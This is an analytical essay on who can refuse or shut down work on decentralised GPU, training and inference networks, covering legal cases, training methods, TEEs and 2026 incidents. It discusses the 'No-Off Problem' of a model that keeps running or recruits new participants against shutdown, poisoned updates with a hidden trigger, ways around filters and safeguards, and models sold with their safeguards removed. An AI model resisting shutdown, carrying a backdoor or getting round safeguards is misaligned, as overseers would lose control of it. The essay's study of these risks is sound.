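In April 2025 Todd Blanche, then deputy attorney general, issued a memorandum to end what he called "regulation by prosecution" of digital assets (Foley's *Tornado Cash and the Legality of Mixers*). That August, two weeks after Storm's verdict, Matthew Galeotti, a senior Justice Department official, said that writing code without bad intent is not a crime. He added that the department would not approve new charges of the kind on which Storm was convicted if the software is truly decentralised, only automates transactions between users and gives no third party custody of their assets.

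This policy should reassure people who write such software now, but a later administration could withdraw it, and the usual time limit for prosecuting federal crimes is five years, longer than a presidential term. In March 2026, seven months after Galeotti's speech, prosecutors also asked to retry Storm. Anyone planning a compute network would be unwise to treat the policy as a change in the law.

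### A GPU has an owner

None of these cases involved a compute network, but *Van Loon* gives a fairly good idea of how its reasoning would apply to one. A GPU is plainly property, because its owner can sell it, keep other people from using it and switch it off. A provider who connects a GPU to an open network, publishes a price and serves anyone who pays closely resembles the vending machine owner, Willett's example of a person with control. Providers therefore cannot rely on the argument that succeeded for Tornado Cash's pools.

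A provider might point out that Tornado Cash also ran on machines that people owned, since Ethereum's validators and thousands of other computers run its code. Willett did not consider those machines because the users had not asked him to. But every Ethereum computer runs the same contracts, so Tornado Cash keeps running if one owner unplugs a machine. Unplugging a rented GPU stops the customer's job there, even if the customer can start it again elsewhere. A court could therefore sensibly order a provider to refuse a job, but it could not order the network to do so, because nobody would have the power to obey.

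A fully automated provider might also make the weak argument that its work isn't a service under Willett's definition because no human effort went into the job. Willett was describing code with nobody behind it, whereas a provider chose to connect the machine, set the price and kept the money. The customer and the provider are also two parties, which is enough for a contract.

### What a provider would be liable for

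Sanctions depend on who the customer is, not what the job does. An American provider who rented a GPU to the Lazarus Group would break the law even if the group used it to render a cartoon. If the same provider ran a model without safeguards for a stranger who wanted to write malware but was not on a sanctions list, sanctions law would not prohibit it. Sanctions therefore do not require providers to refuse most dangerous workloads.

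It would also be hard to obey. A compute provider could check payment addresses against OFAC's list, as the relays did, but a sanctioned customer can make a new address in seconds. OFAC can fine a company for a breach it did not know about, although a criminal conviction requires proof that the breach was wilful. Screening would therefore lower the provider's risk without removing it, and some cautious American providers might stop serving anonymous customers.

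Ordinary criminal law matters more for a job that is dangerous in itself, but Storm's one conviction is a poor guide to how that law would apply. It concerned moving other people's money, which a provider does not do by selling its own computing power. The counts on which the jury divided are more relevant, because a seller of any product or service can conspire to launder money or break sanctions. Compute providers would probably learn more from a verdict on those counts in 2027 than they did from the 2025 verdict, though the new verdict would still depend on what Storm himself knew and did.

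*Cox v. Sony* may help a GPU provider that merely suspects some customers of wrongdoing more than it helps Storm. In that case, the Supreme Court considered an internet provider's responsibility for its subscribers' music piracy. Prosecutors told Failla in April 2026 that Storm's conduct "bears no resemblance" to the case, according to Inner City Press. A GPU provider is much more like an internet provider, since both sell a general-purpose service to many customers, most of whom do nothing wrong. However, *Cox* is a copyright case, and judges might be less forgiving if the customer were building a weapon.

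### Marketplaces, gateways and developers

Some open networks use smart contracts to match customers with machines and pay the providers. In the Fifth Circuit, *Van Loon* would protect such a contract from sanctions if it were immutable. The contract would lose that protection if the developers kept an upgrade key, which is likely in a young network that still needs repairs. The protection would also matter less than it did for Tornado Cash, whose pools did all the mixing. A marketplace contract can't run a model, so a government that wanted to stop a job could target the GPUs instead.

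A gateway is more exposed because it has an operator, usually a company, that can turn customers away and knows more about them than the providers do. The nearest comparison is the Tornado Cash website, which OFAC listed in 2022 and removed in 2025 without any appeals court deciding whether the listing was lawful. Filtering at the gateway might not be a complete defence. According to the DeFi Education Fund, OFAC acknowledged when it sanctioned Semenov in 2023 that he had screened a North Korean wallet on the website. A gateway that collects customers' cryptocurrency and passes it on to providers might also face questions about money transmission, which a provider paid for its own work would not.

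Developers' legal position depends on what they do besides writing code. Someone who publishes software for a compute network, takes no fees and runs nothing has the strongest case under current US policy. A developer who also runs the scheduler and takes a share of each payment looks more like the Samourai developers, who ran a server. The Dutch judgment is the biggest worry for a developer in Europe, because if nobody on a network can refuse a job, that is a result of how its developers designed it. Pertsev's judges thought the mixer in his case was made for hiding money, whereas a GPU network has far more obvious lawful uses. That difference ought to help developers, but no court has tested it.

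### Token holders and published models

Many compute networks also issue tokens that carry votes, and it is unclear what legal risk the holders face. Pitman's ruling would have let OFAC treat a DAO and its voters as part of a sanctionable association. The Fifth Circuit reversed him without deciding that point, though Willett noted that most TORN holders had never taken the steps needed to vote and that the DAO could not change the pools. If a network's token holders could vote to ban a kind of workload or set the rules for providers, a government could more easily argue that they share responsibility for what the network runs. Holders who only bought the token as an investment would have a better defence than those who vote and collect fees.

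The files of an open-weight model are a harder case. Once thousands of people have copies, the developer cannot recall them, just as Tornado Cash's founders could not recall the pools. This suggests that sanctions could not apply to the files. But the developer may still hold a copyright in the files, and Willett listed copyrights among the things that people can own. The answer might depend on whether "the right to exclude" means a right that a court would enforce or a power that the owner could use. Nobody had either over the Tornado Cash pools, so the Fifth Circuit did not need to choose between the two meanings.

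## 2023 to 2026: decentralised training, and who could stop a run

A court can order the owner of a GPU to drop a job, but a large training run needs hundreds or thousands of GPUs working together for weeks. If those GPUs belong to many people, the run may continue even if any one of them leaves. Whether anyone can stop it then depends on who controls the systems that coordinate the GPUs. This was rarely a concern before 2023, because training a large model over ordinary internet connections was too slow to be practical.

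### Training over slow links

A language model consists of billions of numbers called weights. To train it, chips process a batch of text, calculate how to change each weight so that the model would predict the text slightly better, and make the changes. When many chips share the work, each usually has its own copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. The chips must then combine their changes to keep the copies identical. In a data centre they do this several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

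Home internet connections are far too slow to exchange all of a large model's weight changes after every round of training. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, gives the example of DeepSeek v3, a model with 671 billion weights. At 32 bits per weight, sending and receiving one round of changes over a typical 60-megabit connection would take about eight days. DeepSeek v3 needed about 235,000 rounds, so training it this way would take roughly 5,000 years.

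In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues published DiLoCo, a method that avoids most of these exchanges. Every machine starts from the same weights, *θ*, and trains alone for many steps, after which machine *r* has slightly different weights, *θᵣ*. Only then does it report how far it has moved. In its simplest form, the shared update is

new *θ* = *θ* − average of (*θ* − *θᵣ*)

If a weight starts at 1.00 and three machines move it to 0.90, 0.96 and 0.84, the average change is a drop of 0.10, and all three continue from 0.90. With up to 500 steps between exchanges, the machines send up to 500 times less data, and Douillard and colleagues found only a small loss in quality. The loss grows with the number of machines. Epoch AI reports that going from one machine to eight wastes about a third of the computation. On the same trend, 10,000 machines would need about six times as much computation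 as a single data centre.

In 2024, the company Prime Intellect used this method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, across machines on different continents. Each machine trained alone for 100 steps, or about 38 minutes, and then spent seven or eight minutes exchanging updates, so the chips were busy more than 80% of the time.

Later runs sent much less data. Covenant-72B is about seven times as large as the earlier model, but its machines sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes, rounded to two bits each, and saved the rest for later rounds. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that the machines took 70 seconds to exchange changes after every 20 minutes of training.

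DiLoCo and its successors need machines that can hold the whole model, which rules out most home computers. Another company, Pluralis Research, instead splits the model's layers into stages and gives each machine one stage. Text passes through the stages in order, so the machines must send each other a lot of intermediate results. For a model with 8.6 billion weights, the results for each passage of text total 671 megabits, which take more than three seconds to send over a 200-megabit-per-second connection. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built so that machines can compress these results about 100-fold. Machines with the same stage also average 5% of their weights at a time while training continues. The system got 63% as much training out of each unit of computing power as a cluster of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips.

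### One company's sites, or many owners

The same methods can help a company train one model across several of its own data centres, and Kryś and colleagues want policymakers to distinguish this from training by volunteers. They call training distributed when a central organisation coordinates distant sites, as with GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5, and decentralised when a community supplies the computers and nobody is in charge. Companies spread training out mainly because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a ten-gigawatt run across a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometres. If one company owned all the sites, this would be distributed training, despite the article's title. The company could switch the sites off, and a government would know whom to order to do so.

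Real runs fall between the definitions of distributed and decentralised training. Kryś and colleagues class INTELLECT-1 as decentralised because many parties contributed machines, although only approved contributors could join. They look for two kinds of central control: a server that all updates pass through and an organisation that tells each machine what to do. Someone who wanted to stop a run could also use control over its membership list, software or funding. Both distributed and decentralised training could make it easier for a developer to avoid legal thresholds on computing power.

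### The largest open runs

| Run | Weights | Calculations | Who took part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | approved machines, up to 14 at once |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 3 × 10²³ | approved participants |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 5 × 10²³ | at least 70 participants, up to 20 per round, no approval needed |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 3 × 10²² | 330 contributed machines, about 60 at once, automatic checks |

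Pluralis measured the number of calculations it used. The other figures use the common rule of thumb of six calculations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) the model processes. The row for Consilience, a Nous Research project, covers only the first version.

Prime Intellect's second model, INTELLECT-2, involved more than 800 machines. Most of the work was generating practice answers to improve an existing model with 32 billion weights, which is much easier to spread across many machines than training from scratch. Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though the decentralised training may not have been the reason.

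Lidin and colleagues describe Covenant-72B as the largest decentralised training run so far. It performs about as well as LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. It scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (67.1% against 65.6%), but lower on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning (80.6% against 84.3%). That is a respectable result for a model trained on about half as much text, but it leaves Covenant-72B roughly three years behind the leading models.

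At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised runs had used about a thousandth as much computation as leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B falls within the range Epoch described. The computation used to train leading models had recently been growing about fivefold a year, so the gap may be closer to 5,000-fold by late 2026.

Decentralised runs had grown even faster, by about 20-fold a year since 2020. If both trends held, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that this will happen this decade. The 2026 runs don't continue the trend. Covenant-72B did not exceed Epoch AI's range for 2025, and Pluralis-8B used half as much computation as INTELLECT-1, though Pluralis was testing its system, not trying to build a leading model.

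### Who could have stopped them

INTELLECT-1 and Consilience took only approved participants, so whoever approved them could at least have refused newcomers. INTELLECT-1 never had more than 14 machines at once, so persuading a handful of owners to leave would probably have ended the run.

Covenant-72B had no such list. Anyone with eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips could join, and participants were paid through the Bittensor blockchain. But in each round, a scoring program tested some of the submitted updates on small samples of text, ranked the participants and selected up to 20 whose updates would be used. (The project calls this program a validator, but it is unrelated to Ethereum's validators.) Whoever ran the program could have stopped the shared model from improving by selecting nobody.

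Payments and storage were two more weak points. The scores also decided who got paid, and few owners of such expensive chips would have kept them running for long without pay. Participants exchanged updates through storage accounts at one company, Cloudflare, which could have closed those accounts.

The model would have survived any of this, because every participant held a complete copy. If the scoring program had stopped, participants could have set up another and continued training from the latest version, provided enough of them agreed on which program to follow. Covenant AI, the company behind the project, also published the finished model and several intermediate versions for anyone to download.

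Pluralis had a much clearer way to stop Pluralis-8B, which ran from 14 May to 23 June 2026. Contributors' machines could join only the five middle stages. Pluralis ran every machine in the first and last stages, which supplied about 30% of the network's computing power. It also ran four machines in each middle stage and all the machines that averaged the weights. A Pluralis service called the Authorizer checked each newcomer's hardware, connection and software, then issued a short-lived pass that other machines checked. Pluralis could expel a machine by not renewing its pass, or stop the whole run by switching off its own machines.

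The Authorizer rejected 99.98% of 3.3 million requests to join, and nearly nine in ten of those rejections were because the run was full. Many requests came from the same computers trying repeatedly, and 208 of the 612 internet addresses that sent requests eventually got in. So an open network can refuse people on a large scale if one company controls who joins. The Authorizer refused them for lack of room or for technical faults, and all of them wanted to do the same job.

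The contributors could not have stopped the run. About two-thirds of the way through, many of them left at once, and the model's error rose briefly but recovered within a few thousand steps without Pluralis intervening. Pluralis had its own machines in every stage, so even if all the contributors had left, it could have continued more slowly, as it had before it let them in. Avraham and colleagues write that "this run was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes", but they hope to build a system that works without central coordination.

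### The No-Off Problem

Alexander Long, a Pluralis researcher, had already described the main danger of such a system in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024). He points out that a few people can cut the power to a company's data centre, but a decentralised model keeps running for as long as enough of the swarm (the participating machines) stays online. To stop a dangerous model, the participants would have to withdraw their machines at about the same time, and a persuasive enough model might recruit new participants.

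How many is enough depends on how the network stores the model. If every machine holds a complete copy, as in Covenant-72B, one machine can keep the model available, though it can't serve many users or train it quickly. If the network splits the model into *S* stages with *R* copies of each, it needs at least one copy of every stage. Suppose each machine leaves with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance that every stage survives is then

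(1 − *q*^*R*)^*S*

With seven stages and 16 copies of each, the model has an 82% chance of surviving if 80% of machines leave, a 24% chance if 90% leave, and almost no chance if 99% leave. On Ethereum, a transaction still goes through if 99% of validators refuse it. A model split into stages is therefore easier to stop than a transaction, but most of the owners still have to act, and the remaining owners could restore the lost stages from any full backup.

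Paying participants makes it harder to get them to stop a run. Anyone who leaves a successful model gives up income, and newcomers have to turn it down. If the network divides its revenue among whoever does the work, the incentive to stay also grows as others leave. If operators withdraw half of the machines, those who remain could earn up to twice as much per machine, as long as they can still serve the customers. Tornado Cash's users, by contrast, had less reason to stay as others left.

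Long suggests an emergency measure against networks that only spot-check participants' work and confiscate the deposits of those they catch. A government or a rich opponent could join repeatedly, send in bad updates and accept the lost deposits until the training failed. This would not work if the network could check all the work with little computation, and outsiders might then have to disrupt the communications infrastructure. Sending bad updates also wouldn't work against a finished model, which no longer needs them.

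Covenant-72B's scoring program would have made this sort of sabotage difficult, because it was designed to reject bad updates and limited how much any one participant could change the model. But whoever ran the program could have stopped the run much more easily. The No-Off Problem becomes serious when a network keeps that protection but nobody controls the scoring program any more.

Kryś and colleagues share the concern and extend it to models that anyone can download. Even after such a model is released, running it for many people requires specialised chips, most of which are in data centres that a government can find. A network with no central control could remove that opportunity for governments to intervene too.

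### The case that open training is safer

Despite the No-Off Problem, Long argues that decentralised training would reduce the overall risk from advanced AI. Companies now race one another and keep their methods secret. If the largest models required people to pool their computers, companies would have less reason to race, and smaller countries could own a share of a leading model. The training data and methods would be public, so outsiders could look for problems. The participants would govern the model together, and none of them could take a copy and remove its safeguards. Long's employer is building such systems and would profit if people believed this, but his arguments should still be judged on their merits.

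Public data would help because someone who found instructions for making weapons in the training text could object before the run finished, which is rarely possible with a company's secret data. But developers often can't predict a model's behaviour from its training data, so Long overstates the benefit in saying that openness removes the risk of hidden dangerous behaviour altogether. Open participation also adds a risk, since a stranger might send in an update that improves the model in general while teaching it to misbehave on a secret cue. A test that only measures general improvement, like the main one in Covenant-72B, could miss this.

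### Weights that nobody can take

Splitting a model into stages doesn't keep it secret for long, because an attacker can join the network, copy one stage, and rejoin under new names until it has them all. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) proposes to prevent this by changing the stages periodically so that copies from different times don't fit together.

In a simplified example, two neighbouring stages hold one number each, 6 and 2, and only their product, 12, affects the model's answers. The network picks a random number, say 5, multiplies the first number by it and divides the second by it, giving 30 and 0.4. The product is still 12. Later it does the same with 3, giving 90 and about 0.133. An attacker who copied the first stage before this later change and the second stage after it has 30 and 0.133, which multiply to about 4, so the stolen model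 doesn't work. Real stages contain large grids of numbers (matrices), so the network multiplies a matrix in one stage by a random matrix and a matrix in the next stage by the random matrix's inverse. The machines then delete the random matrix.

Long and colleagues changed two small models, with half a billion and one billion weights, 10,000 times without affecting their performance. Changing a model every 30 seconds slowed its answers by 3%. An attacker could repair a mismatched copy with further training, but this took at least 60% as much text as training from scratch. In 2024 Long had proposed a stricter standard, that stealing a model should cost at least as much as training a new one. Still, having to spend 60% of the cost of training a leading model would deter nearly everyone.

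The protection also depends on having few copies of each stage. Long and colleagues estimate the chance that an attacker collects a matching set as roughly

(*T* − 2) × (3*pR*)^*S*

where *p* is the attacker's share of the machines and *T* is the number of times the network has changed the stages. The table applies this to a model with seven stages, an attacker with 1% of the machines and a change every 30 seconds for 40 days. It also gives the chance that the model survives when 80% of the machines leave.

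| Copies of each stage | Chance that an attacker collects the model | Chance that the model survives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | about 4% | 2.5% |
| 16 | near certain, within hours | 82% |

Extra copies of a model make it harder to shut down but easier to steal. Keeping the weights secret therefore means limiting the copies, so a smaller group could shut the model down, which partly answers the No-Off Problem. However, few people could do so deliberately, because participants in the proposed network wouldn't be told which stage they were running.

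Pluralis-8B gives only partial evidence that weights can stay secret. Contributors never received the model's first or last stage, so none of them could assemble the whole model. Pluralis ran machines in all seven stages and could easily have assembled it. Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever had the full weights, which is true of the contributors but hard to reconcile with Pluralis's role.

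### A vote to stop

Shared governance is supposed to block harmful changes. If two-thirds of participants must agree before anyone can retrain the model, a group with slightly more than a third of the votes can prevent a dangerous retraining. But if the same rule applies to switching the model off, that group can also keep a dangerous model running. Long's argument covers the first case but barely addresses the second.

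A network could make it easier to stop a model than to change it, for instance by letting a third of the votes shut it down. A competitor might then buy that third to get rid of a rival. Long would also give out ownership in proportion to the computing power people contribute. If votes followed ownership, the people with the most votes would lose the most income from a shutdown.

A vote to stop a run would also have to be enforced. Participants who lost the vote could leave their machines on, and the model would still work if together they had a copy of every stage. Pluralis could have enforced a decision to stop by switching off its own machines and refusing to renew passes, but only because it had the central control that a fully decentralised network would give up. Allen and colleagues find that mainstream AI developers have yet to adopt decentralised governance in any real way, so there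 is little experience to draw on.

### How much computing power an open network could gather

Long's claim about racing depends on open networks being able to outgrow any company. Long compares Bitcoin with Meta, which planned to own 350,000 H100 chips by the end of 2024. Those chips would use 0.24 gigawatts at full power. Bitcoin's computers used about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, around 70 times as much. They can't train AI models, but Long takes them as a sign of how much hardware people will connect to a network that pays them.

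Electricity is a poor basis for the comparison, because AI chips cost far more than Bitcoin computers for the same power use. Epoch AI instead compares costs, and values Bitcoin's equipment at about $30 billion, which would buy roughly one gigawatt of AI data centre. That could train a leading model of 2025, but it would match one very large site, not dozens. Long's ratio would also imply about 25 million H100s, while Epoch AI counted the equivalent of 15.7 million worldwide at the end of 2025.

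Volunteers alone would probably supply much less. At its peak in 2020, Folding@home, a project in which people lent their computers to medical research, could have done about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations in 100 days, similar to the number used to train GPT-4. Taking Folding@home and Bitcoin as guides, Epoch AI thinks the largest decentralised networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold. Growth on that scale would allow much larger runs than Covenant-72B, but it gives little support to Long's view that open networks would dwarf the biggest companies.

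Long also points out that companies could connect their own data centres to an open network. Epoch AI thinks the leading companies are unlikely to do this, because they can afford to build data centres that train more efficiently.

Coordination may be as hard as finding the machines. Pluralis-8B had far more applicants than places, but ran on no more than about 60 contributed machines at a time. Once contributors joined, the shared directory that machines used to find each other became nine to ten times slower, and averaging the weights in the middle stages took up to eight times as long. To match a leading company, a network that overcame these problems would still need hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. Most such chips are in data centres owned by companies that a government can identify and order to leave the network.

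## 2023 to 2026: GPU rental and inference networks, and who in them can say no

Running a finished model, unlike training a large one, takes only one willing provider. Whether anyone refuses a request depends on the few parties who handle it and how much of it they can see.

Suppose a customer wants to write malware using an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. The customer could rent a GPU and run the model on it, send prompts to a model that someone else runs, or use a model inside protected hardware, where even the machine's owner can't read the prompts.

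### Renting a GPU

Akash, a marketplace that added GPUs in 2023, works like an auction. The customer posts their hardware requirements and maximum price on Akash's blockchain, and providers' software bids for the job. The customer sends the program to the winning provider only after choosing a bid.

When it bids, a provider might see that a customer with a certain blockchain address wants one H100 chip and 100 gigabytes of memory. It could refuse requests from that address, but it couldn't tell from this information whether the job was malware or medical research. After the auction it learns which software package the customer wants to run, and it can end the rental at any time. Because it owns the machine, it could also search the customer's files and memory, but that takes skill, and customers who found out would probably leave. If the provider ends the rental, the customer can post the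 same request again and choose another bidder.

Akash's chat website is stricter. AkashChat's *Terms of Service* forbid users from generating malware or security exploits, and allow the site to review content and suspend accounts. But someone who loses an account there can still rent a GPU on the marketplace and run the same model.

Another rental network, io.net, draws on GPUs in more than 138 countries. One company runs the closed-source software that assigns jobs to machines, according to the newsletter Own Your Mind's *Distributed hardware, centralised control* (2026). Although other people own the machines, that company could refuse a customer at the network level by blocking them from every machine at once. To do so, it would have to recognise the customer or the job.

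### Sending prompts to someone else's model

Chutes runs on Bittensor, which is divided into specialised markets called subnets. Its computing power comes from providers, which Bittensor calls miners, and validators evaluate their work, as Own Your Mind explains. Customers open an account with Chutes Global Corp., a company registered in Delaware, and never deal with the miners.

Chutes' *Terms of Service* (2026) resemble those of an ordinary cloud company. Customers may not use the service to create malware, break into computer systems, or develop biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. They also may not try to bypass content filters or open extra accounts to escape enforcement. Chutes can suspend or close accounts and restrict models. Customers must give accurate account information but can pay in Bittensor's cryptocurrency.

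Chutes handles the malware request differently depending on which model the customer picks. It marks some of its models as confidential and runs them in protected hardware on the Bittensor network. It calls the rest standard models, and may send prompts for them to outside companies, some of them in Asia. Those companies can read the prompts and may run their own filters, which can block or alter a prompt or an answer. They can also require Chutes to cut off a customer's access to a standard model without warning. A customer who thinks of Chutes as an open network may therefore be using the servers of a conventional company that can refuse the request.

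Customers can also publish their own code or models to run on Chutes. The company doesn't review these, though it can remove any that it reasonably believes break its rules or put someone at risk.

Chutes says it does not review prompts or answers in advance. It relies on reports, including those from the outside companies. The customer would probably get the malware unless the model refused or an outside company's filter blocked the request. A victim might report it later, but would first have to find out where the malware came from.

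Other networks have no company in Chutes' position. Petals, a research project released in 2022, splits a model's layers among volunteers. A volunteer can decline to host a model or switch off the machine, but usually can't judge a particular prompt because volunteers receive numbers instead of the customer's text. Whoever holds the first layers may still be able to work out the text. Morpheus is a marketplace of independent providers that anyone can join, so a customer refused by one provider can look for another.

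### A correct answer can still be harmful

Many networks check their providers' work for cheating, as Lin and Zhang's spot checks do. Malware would pass these checks if the right model wrote it. *HadAgent* (Jimenez, Weatherspoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that fixes the model's weights, the prompt and the settings so that every honest machine produces exactly the same output. Another machine checks a result by running the same prompt and comparing the outputs. The prototype caught every tampered record with no false alarms and excluded cheating machines within two rounds.

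A result that passes shows only that

output = model(prompt)

Allen and colleagues call this computational integrity. They make a similar point about web data. A trusted computer can show that a weather report came from a certain website, but not that the report is right.

This kind of check can even discourage refusal. Suppose a provider reads the malware request and sends back "I can't help with that" instead of the model's answer. The second machine reruns the prompt, gets the malware and marks the provider as a cheat. HadAgent also tracks missed deadlines, so a provider that ignored the prompt could lose its trusted status too. The provider would do better to refuse before accepting the job, if the network allows that.

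Bittensor's validators score answers instead of requiring an exact match, which Jimenez and colleagues criticise as subjective. But scoring could help with refusal, because a subnet could give harmful answers low scores. A network that checks answers by rerunning prompts could get a similar result by making a filter part of the program that every provider must run. Providers that skipped the filter would fail the check.

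### Prompts that the machine's owner can't read

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is protected hardware that keeps its memory encrypted, so the owner of the machine can't read what is inside. Phala and NEAR AI run models in TEEs, and Venice is a gateway that resells this kind of service. The security researcher Andrew Miller describes how such a request works (Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*):

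1. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the software loaded on it and signs the result. This signed statement is the attestation.
2. The customer's computer compares that fingerprint with the fingerprint of the source code the provider has published. Changing one line of the code would change the fingerprint.
3. If the two match, the customer's computer encrypts the prompt so that only the software inside the TEE can read it.
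4. The gateway passes on the encrypted prompt.
5. A program inside the TEE decrypts the prompt and hands it to the model. The answer goes back encrypted.

| Participant | What it can see | What it can refuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gateway | the customer's account, and anything sent outside the encryption | the customer |
| Machine's owner | which software is running and how busy the machine is | a model, or all work on the machine |
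| Software inside the TEE | the prompt and the answer | a particular prompt, if its authors included a filter |

A machine's owner who uses a TEE can no longer refuse a particular prompt. With Chutes' end-to-end encryption, the gateway cannot refuse one either. Chutes still forbids customers to write malware with its confidential models, but neither Chutes nor the miner can read the prompts to find out who is doing so.

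The software inside can still refuse a workload. If the published code includes a filter, attestation lets outsiders confirm that the filter is running. Several proposals for building refusal into open networks rely on this, but attestation can't show how well the filter recognises malware.

Attestation can also confirm that a model has no safeguards. In October 2026 NEAR AI launched "abliterated" models for cybersecurity, which have been altered so that they rarely decline a request. It advertises them as a way to find security flaws before attackers do. In November it published "The Right to Run", which defends opening them to every account, and said it enforces limits elsewhere. If the hardware hides the prompts, those limits have to work through customers' accounts or through other software inside the TEE.

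The first of the three dangerous workloads, an open-weight model without its safeguards, is now an ordinary commercial product. There is a reasonable case for selling such models, because defenders need models that will discuss attacks.

### Flaws in and around the protected hardware

In November 2026 an attacker got into one of NEAR AI's servers through a flaw in SGLang, a widely used program for running models. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says that the attacker could have watched requests, including confidential ones, as the server processed them. The attacker also downloaded account details for about 100 users and the data of 18 agents, which were running outside the trusted execution environment (TEE).

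The hardware worked as its makers promised. It protects data from the machine's owner but not from mistakes in the software inside, and attestation would have confirmed that the flawed software was running exactly as published. Miller reports that a company called teemoon had reviewed every version of NEAR AI's software since July. In August, teemoon pointed out that some of SGLang's controls had no password, but it missed the two further flaws that the attacker used.

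Phala hadn't switched on its TEE protection properly. Attackers got in through a monitoring system outside the TEE and reached a server running in developer mode. Miller says the TEE should have stopped them if Phala had used it as intended.

A researcher who goes by KTibow found that, at Venice, the key for encrypting answers was sent outside the encryption. Someone inside Venice could have swapped in a different key and read the answers. Volunteers had missed this in four reviews of the same code since March, including one by Miller.

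Miller knows of only one professional audit, from 2025, of the software these services share. An attested filter would run on the same kind of software, so a customer who found a flaw in that software might be able to bypass the filter while the attestation still looked correct. This is much harder than signing up with another provider, and the difficulty would probably stop most casual users.

### OpenRouter drops three providers

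OpenRouter is a gateway that passes prompts to many companies that run models. On 22 November 2026, it announced that it had removed three of them because of leaked data, not dangerous requests. For the same reason, it stopped listing 125 endpoints (providers' connections for particular models) as keeping no customer data, according to OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026).

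A study by the security company Dragos exposed the leaks. From July to November, Dragos sent nearly two million prompts containing unique web links and working passwords for empty Amazon accounts. The prompts were meant only for the model, so if someone used a password, Dragos knew that a person or program had taken it from a prompt. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that attackers were stealing data from three hosting companies, none of which knew until Dragos told them. Resellers and a Chinese AI lab also used some of the planted secrets.

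The study shows that many people can read a prompt once it leaves the customer's computer. The same access would let a provider spot a request for malware, if it chose to look. The study also shows that a gateway may know little about its providers. OpenRouter had listed some of them as keeping no data, and learned only from outside researchers that this wasn't always true. A gateway that asked its providers to refuse dangerous requests would have the same difficulty checking that they did.

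OpenRouter hadn't named the three companies by 1 December, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). Miller says they were apparently AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala. These may not be the same three companies where Dragos found attackers, because OpenRouter also links to a notice about leaked prompts from Together, which isn't on Miller's list.

Phala lost most of its traffic. OpenRouter had sent it 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, and sent nothing after 11 November. The traffic ended eight days before Dragos published its study, so either OpenRouter acted on an early warning or Phala had already stopped taking requests. OpenRouter hardly needed Phala, which had supplied at most 0.3% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens OpenRouter handles each day.

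Gateways can therefore have the kind of influence that relays had on Ethereum in 2022. OpenRouter couldn't switch off Phala's machines, and customers could still go to Phala directly. But a provider that could lose most of its income has a strong reason to follow a gateway's rules, and OpenRouter says providers will have to meet a rising standard to stay. So far that standard concerns data. If OpenRouter added a rule about dangerous requests, many providers would probably accept it.

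### How decentralised the networks are

In June 2026 Own Your Mind scored 14 compute networks out of 20 for how widely they spread control of their infrastructure. The scores ranged from 6 to 16:

| Network | Score | Main reason given |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flux | 16 | about 7,000 machines in 67 countries, open to anyone |
| Morpheus | 15 | independent providers, open to anyone |
| Akash | 12 | anyone can run jobs, but some central points remain |
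| io.net | 10 | machines in many countries, but one company assigns the jobs |
| Phala | 8 | still at an early stage |
| Render | 6 | about 15,670 operators, but they need approval to join |

Render has more than twice as many operators as Flux has machines, but it ranks last because operators need the network's approval to join. This scoring makes sense for studying refusal, since a network that approves its members can also expel them.

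By Wu's count, only a small fraction of io.net's listed devices were active, which suggests that its machines are less widely spread than the company's figures imply. Allen and colleagues repeat the complaint that many cryptocurrency projects are "decentralized in name only". Jimenez and colleagues describe TensorOpera, which also runs models on scattered GPUs, as centrally run.

The newsletter's publisher owns the tokens of four of the networks it scored: Akash, Golem, Morpheus and Render. Those four average 11.8, compared with 10.9 for the other ten. The gap is too small to suggest favouritism, and one of the four came last. A bigger weakness is that the score covers who runs the machines but not where the customers come from. Phala's reliance on OpenRouter for customers didn't count against it, and a network near the top of the list could have a similar dependence.

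### A model that one letter could switch off

At 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026, the AI company Anthropic received a US government order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered people inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that it came from the Commerce Department.

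Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to do this to be sure of complying. Anthropic presumably had no quick way to tell which customers were foreign nationals, since an email address and a payment card don't show citizenship.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said this had turned up only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts. It said applying the same standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases of leading models.

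The government lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). It had let some approved organisations use Mythos 5 again the week before.

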